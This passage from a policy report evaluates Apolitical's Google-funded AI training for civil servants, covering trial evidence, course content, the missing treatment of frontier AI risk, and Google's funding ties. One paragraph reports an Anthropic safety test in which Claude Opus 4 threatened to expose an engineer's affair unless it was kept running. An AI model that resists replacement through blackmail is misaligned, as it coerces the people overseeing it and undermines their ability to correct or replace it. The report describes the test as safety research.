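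Even those would be smaller in a four-hour online course. The judges had more than twice as much teaching, along with live instructors, homework and a final project, all built around one tool for one profession. They could earn a certificate from a Swiss university, and the most engaged 1% would win a trip to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of the judges handed in at least one assignment. In the UAE, by contrast, about half of the officials enrolled in Apolitical's compulsory course had finished it after two months.

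Other recent studies of AI in public-sector work provide less evidence about training. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial of access to generative AI tools, in which the benefits to quality and efficiency depended on the task. Participants wanted more training in writing prompts, but the trial did not test whether this would help. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes productivity gains in two Brazilian government cases that used a structured method for working with AI. Its author also proposed the course that teaches the method. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of training from that of the tools.

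The study closest to the Campus in format, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed 87 university educators through a self-paced online course and examined the chatbots they built and more than 17,000 messages. The educators readily used the parts of a prompt for which they had a template, but rarely went beyond it. They tested their chatbots on routine questions and seldom revised them, and their tests missed 74% of the ways in which users later tried to misuse the bots. Still, users outside the course adopted 17% of the chatbots, so some of the learning carried over into practice. For a course on drafting letters, this suggests that a fixed checklist, with items such as whether the deadline is right and the reason is true, would help more than general advice to be careful.

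Older research on civil service training gives some grounds for optimism. In Ghana, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues tested a module on innovation for mid-level officials, which the civil service delivered at random through its standard training for a year. *Can training improve organizational culture?* (2020) reports that organisational culture and performance improved 6 to 18 months later. The whole effect came from training officials as individuals, and training entire units together had no effect. A government can evidently improve its work with a simple course at full scale. But the subject was not AI, and the officials attended sessions taught by civil service staff (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, *Training for Productivity*, trial registration, 2019), which is quite different from working through online lessons alone.

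The Ghanaian research also identified a problem that courses cannot fix. In *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues found ministries where junior officials felt unable to raise new ideas and where staff blamed low productivity on a lack of resources. An official whose training helped them spot a flaw in an algorithm may not dare to mention it in such an office.

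The UK's 2023 round of One Big Thing, which taught data skills, is the best guide to the likely effect of a short online course on a whole civil service. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) reports that 42% of civil servants registered, about a third completed the initial online modules and about 10% logged the full seven hours of learning. In one business unit, participants' average test score rose from 6.3 correct answers before the training to 6.9 after it. Across the civil service, participants' ratings of their own awareness and confidence rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

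These gains are tiny and may be overstated, because the evaluation relied on volunteers and had no comparison group. The Cabinet Office argues that very small improvements can still be worthwhile across a large organisation, which is fair if the course is cheap. Campus learners might gain more, since AI was newer to most of them than averages and charts were to British officials.

No independent evaluation of the Campus has been found, and none of these trials includes its courses. The Pakistani trial's design would suit it well. A government that already runs a Campus course on its own platform could give a random half of the learners an extra lesson on its approved tools and rules, then use the tools' logs to compare how the two groups use them.

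## Frontier AI risk in the courses and Google's funding

A trial could show whether the Campus improves how officials use AI, but not whether its courses teach the right subjects. Most of Apolitical's published material about the courses covers using AI tools and avoiding harm from a government's own systems. One course deals with AI regulation in general, and none of the outlines mentions frontier AI risk. Google builds frontier AI and pays for the Campus through Google.org, so it is reasonable to ask whether Google has influenced the content.

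### What the seven courses cover

Anyone can read lessons from the introductory course without signing in. For the other six courses, Apolitical's public outlines give only aims and topics, so the lessons may still cover a subject marked "Not listed" in the table.

| Course | Using AI | Risks in government's own use | Regulation | Frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government (lessons and outline) | Trying out tools, finding tasks AI could help with | Harm to citizens, bias, accountability | Not listed | Not listed |
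| AI Fundamentals (outline) | Examples from several sectors | Trust, fairness, privacy, ethics | Current rules and how they might change | Not listed |
| AI Leadership (short description) | Skills and culture for adoption | Responsible use, without details | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI and Healthcare (outline) | Assessing AI products for a health system | Ethical and practical problems | Regulatory problems in health care | Not listed |
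| Prompt Engineering (outline) | Writing and refining prompts | Evaluating AI's answers | Not listed | Not listed |
| Procurement (outline) | Making public purchasing more efficient | Ethical and legal risks | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI and Climate (outline) | Energy, city planning, nature protection | Environmental cost of AI | What governments can do about that cost | Not listed |

The fundamentals course is the most likely to include something on frontier AI. Stanford HAI lists social implications and regulation among its core topics, and a discussion of how the rules might change could easily cover the most capable systems. But the course dates from August 2024, so anything it taught about those systems would need rewriting by now.

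The programme promotes AI adoption, but its courses also cover risks. Apolitical wants officials who take the health course to work out "if and how AI is worth investing in", which allows them to conclude that it isn't. In the introductory course, Apolitical asks learners to pick the riskiest uses from a list that includes identifying vulnerable children and predicting crime, then presents a real case in which a government caused significant harm to citizens. In another lesson, Apolitical recommends consulting the public, strengthening cybersecurity, testing AI tools and explaining how government systems work. An official could learn from these lessons why a benefits algorithm needs an audit, but not how to carry one out.

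In the cleverest exercise, learners read part of a lesson on how AI differs from human intelligence, and Apolitical then reveals that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote it. Learners go back and look for mistakes, such as the statement that AI systems are not biased. This is good practice for a caseworker who has to check a plausible draft. However, Apolitical assures learners that they didn't need a manual or a course to spot the differences. That was roughly true of Bard in 2023, but it is poor preparation for newer chatbots, whose mistakes are often harder to notice.

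### "Not as scary" in late 2026

The introductory course matters most because Rwanda, India and the UAE use it, so about two-thirds of Campus learners have taken some version of it. Apolitical promises learners at the start that they will find AI "not as scary or even as 'intelligent' as you first thought", and repeats this in the last lesson, adding that AI is also not as new as they thought.

This is fair enough as encouragement, since someone too nervous to open a chatbot won't learn much about its faults. Scott has described government leaders as unsettled by AI and short of places to ask "dumb" questions, in a conversation with the head of Google.org that Google published as *Building Skilled Governments*.

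Apolitical teaches that AI processes information quickly but is "no match" for human creativity and judgement. This description of AI is badly out of date. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. It is hard to see how a system could do that without something very like creativity, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

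The phrase "not as scary" has also aged badly. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a safety report on its model Claude Opus 4, which described a test involving a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the company kept it running. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, but an official whose only training was a course on how AI is less frightening than it looks would still be poorly prepared to interpret the result.

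The lessons are also dated in smaller ways. The one on what AI is cites web pages that Apolitical consulted in August and September 2023. It dates research on intelligent machines to the middle of the 19th century, presumably a slip for the 20th, and counts traffic lights and self-checkouts as everyday AI. Those examples make the technology feel familiar but give learners little idea of what the newest systems can do.

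Scott told Google.org's head that leaders need to understand "just the colossal pace of change". Apolitical could add that point to its most popular course by rewriting a few paragraphs.

### What officials sign up for

Apolitical's best defence of its emphasis on tools is that officials ask for them. In its July 2025 report, Apolitical gives registration numbers for six topics covered in its online events in 2024–2025.

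| Event topic | Registrations |
|---|---|
| How to use AI tools in your work in government | 2,757 |
| How to use AI to speed up your work | 2,408 |
| Designing effective AI prompts | 2,011 |
| Regulating AI: lessons from around the world | 845 |
| Open data in the age of AI | 636 |
| Guarding democracy in the age of AI | 473 |

The three topics on tools, speed and prompts drew 7,176 registrations, or 79% of the total, against 1,954 for regulation, open data and democracy. Apolitical concludes that public servants want practical training. They probably do, but the numbers also depend on which events were offered and how they were promoted. Apolitical ran more than 30 events, chose which topics to offer and chart, and doesn't report how often it covered each topic or how heavily it advertised the events. It is also easier to attract people to a session on saving time than to one on protecting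 democracy.

The six topics drew 9,130 registrations, slightly more than the roughly 9,000 people Apolitical counts at all its events. Many people must therefore have registered more than once or not attended.

None of the six topics was frontier AI, so the chart doesn't measure demand for it. For regulation, the number of sign-ups matters less than who signed up. If even a tenth of those 845 people help write their country's AI rules, the event may have done more for regulation than a much larger event on prompts.

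### Where the Campus does deal with governance

Some of the Campus's work outside the courses comes closer to regulation. Speakers at its events have included Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament whom Apolitical describes as a former rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, and Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The introductory lesson on what AI is cites an article by Paul Waller on Apolitical's site about how to define AI for regulation.

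An official who tests or regulates frontier models could qualify for the Government AI 100. But the three new members Apolitical (2026) highlighted in January were Singapore's digital minister, the UK's director of public sector AI adoption, and Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister of Rwanda, where the Campus's course is compulsory. Leonardo Quattrucci, one of the three outside experts who reviewed the nominations, had also reviewed the Campus's leadership course. The list therefore partly reflects Apolitical's own network and is not much of a guide to who works on AI safety.

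The project with India's Capacity Building Commission, which began in August 2026, is the most serious attempt to go beyond basic skills. Apolitical (2026) says it will examine what officials in different roles need to know about AI governance, and what policies, structures and accountability mechanisms their institutions need. The partners plan to interview senior officials and experts, review existing research, and test specific questions, such as whether governments should allow staff to use public chatbots for official work, and whether they should create specialist jobs or retrain existing staff. Courses will follow as the work develops.

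All of this concerns how governments authorise, oversee and deploy AI themselves. The announcement doesn't mention regulating the companies that develop it. The project still overlaps somewhat with frontier AI risk because it covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A ministry that uses an agent has to decide what the agent may do without approval, keep a record of what it did, and be able to stop it. These are small, practical versions of the problem of keeping control of AI, and officials who had dealt with them would probably find the larger problem easier to understand.

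### Two ways to build specialist knowledge

BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* covers almost exactly what the Campus outlines leave out. The free online course takes about 40 hours, ten times as long as Apolitical's introduction. Participants take it over six days or six weeks. For each of its six units, they spend four to five hours on readings and exercises, then two hours in a live small-group discussion led by someone who works in AI governance.

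The course covers the policies and institutions that shape how companies develop and release frontier AI. Many of its examples are American, and others come from the UK, the EU and China. BlueDot excludes organisations' internal rules on using AI. It accepts engineers, lawyers, diplomats and people considering a change of career. BlueDot lists the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models), the European Commission, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its alumni's employers. That list doesn't show what the alumni learned, and BlueDot's course page gives no test results. Still, the long reading and live argument suit a subject in which officials must weigh uncertain claims from companies and their critics.

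The UK AI Security Institute builds capacity mainly by hiring specialists to test models. Officials can't learn that work from a short course, but the institute's staff have also developed training on frontier AI for them. It has reached more than 400 civil servants and is in high demand, according to one of its creators, quoted in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Four hundred people is less than 0.1% of the Campus's total, but this uptake suggests that officials will sign up for such training when somebody offers it, which Apolitical's event figures couldn't show.

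### Does the Campus neglect what matters most?

Most learners, such as Rwanda's many frontline workers, can do nothing about frontier AI. That is the obvious reply to a critic who might argue that, if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, the world's largest AI training programme for officials should prepare them for that rather than teach them to write better prompts. A nurse needs to know that a chatbot can get a dose wrong, and gains little from a lesson on evaluating whether a model can help make weapons. Very few officials anywhere do such evaluations, and those who do need far more than four hours of teaching.

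The reply is right about nurses but much weaker for the senior civil servants who take the leadership course, since they might advise a minister on whether to fund a testing institute or back a law on frontier models. An hour on what such models can do, and what a government would need in order to check this, would be a small addition to the course and would reach people who could act on it. The reply also doesn't justify telling everyone that AI is less scary than they thought, since Apolitical can leave frontier AI out of a beginners' course without reassuring beginners about it.

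Adoption itself may also make governments safer. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, written about the US federal government, argues that officials who fall behind on AI will be unable to respond to the existential challenges it creates, and may have to adopt it in a rush during a crisis. It also warns that hasty adoption could lead to unsafe deployments or leave government systems open to exploitation. On this view, basic training is useful preparation, as long as it also teaches caution.

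A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed with *The AI Adoption Gap*, arguing that governments lack the will to regulate AI rather than the competence, and that officials who depend on AI systems will be less willing to restrict them. Neither side offers direct evidence. People can welcome some uses of AI and reject others. In a 2024 survey by IE University, which Apolitical helped to publish, 79% of Europeans supported AI for tasks such as managing traffic but opposed it in sensitive areas such as parole decisions. But few respondents relied on AI in their jobs, so the commenter could still be right about officials. Forethought's argument seems stronger for the staff who would have to work with AI in an emergency, while the commenter's seems stronger for ministers and senior officials, who decide what to restrict.

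### Google's interest in the training

The conflict-of-interest argument has four premises:

1. Google develops frontier AI, including its Gemini models.
2. Google sells technology to governments, through a division called Google Public Sector.
3. Governments regulate Google, both as an AI developer and in its other businesses.
4. Google.org pays to train officials, some of whom buy technology or help to regulate it.

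Google therefore stands to gain if those officials become comfortable with AI, buy more of it, and see little need to restrict the companies that make it. All four premises of this argument are true. Google also does little to keep its philanthropy separate from its sales. Karen Dahut, the chief executive of Google Public Sector, announced $15 million of Google.org's training grants at that division's summit (Dahut, 2024, *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce*). Google published the conversation between Scott and the head of Google.org on its public policy website. They talk about helping governments adopt AI and making guidance on it easier to follow, but not about rules for AI developers.

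This establishes an incentive, but showing influence would also require evidence that Google changed the courses or that Apolitical avoided certain subjects to please it. Apolitical denies that Google changed the courses, saying that their content is "independently researched and designed by Apolitical, with and for governments".

The courses offer some support for that. They show Bard's mistakes to hundreds of thousands of officials, which a funder trying to promote its products would be unlikely to want. The lesson on what AI is mentions ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, none of which is Google's. Apolitical's climate course also covers the environmental impact of AI, an awkward subject for a company with many data centres.

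The lack of frontier AI risk in the course outlines is weak evidence of Google's influence. The omission would suit Google, but it has simpler explanations. Officials sign up for practical sessions, and most of them work far from any AI developer. Australia's and New Zealand's own training also focuses on safe everyday use.

Self-censorship is harder to rule out. Apolitical has received more than one grant from Google.org and presumably hopes for another. A company in that position might avoid offering a course on how to regulate AI developers, even if nobody at Google asked it to. Apolitical could address part of the concern by publishing its grant agreements and stating whether Google's staff see course material before release.

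The two organisations also work together beyond the Campus. In March 2026 Apolitical became a strategic partner in Google.org's $30 million Impact Challenge, a fund for non-profits and social enterprises that help governments use generative AI and agents in public services. A year earlier, Apolitical launched a course on quantum computing for policymakers, developed with Google's quantum research group, Google Quantum AI. A promise of independence would mean much less for that course than it does for the Campus, because Google's experts contributed directly to it and Google is a leading developer of quantum computers. Still, Apolitical named Google as its partner, so learners could take that into account, and planned to include speakers from universities, governments and other companies.

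Google.org also supports several of the alternatives to the Campus. Of the $15 million Dahut announced, $10 million was for the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit that has trained 550 senior federal officials in AI since 2019, and $5 million was for InnovateUS. A Google.org gift also supports Stanford HAI's leadership programme for officials. With Apolitical's $7 million, this funding comes to at least $22 million, excluding the Stanford gift.

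Of these grants, the one to InnovateUS has the clearest link between funding and course content. Dahut said that its curriculum would include access to Google Career Certificates, the company's own training programme. Google disclosed this, and the certificates may well be useful, but officials who take them are learning about AI from a company that wants to sell it to them. The Campus outlines include nothing comparable.

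An American official who prefers AI training that Google doesn't fund therefore has fewer options than the number of programmes suggests. A government could avoid this problem by paying for the missing lesson on frontier AI itself, perhaps starting from the material that the UK AI Security Institute already uses with civil servants.
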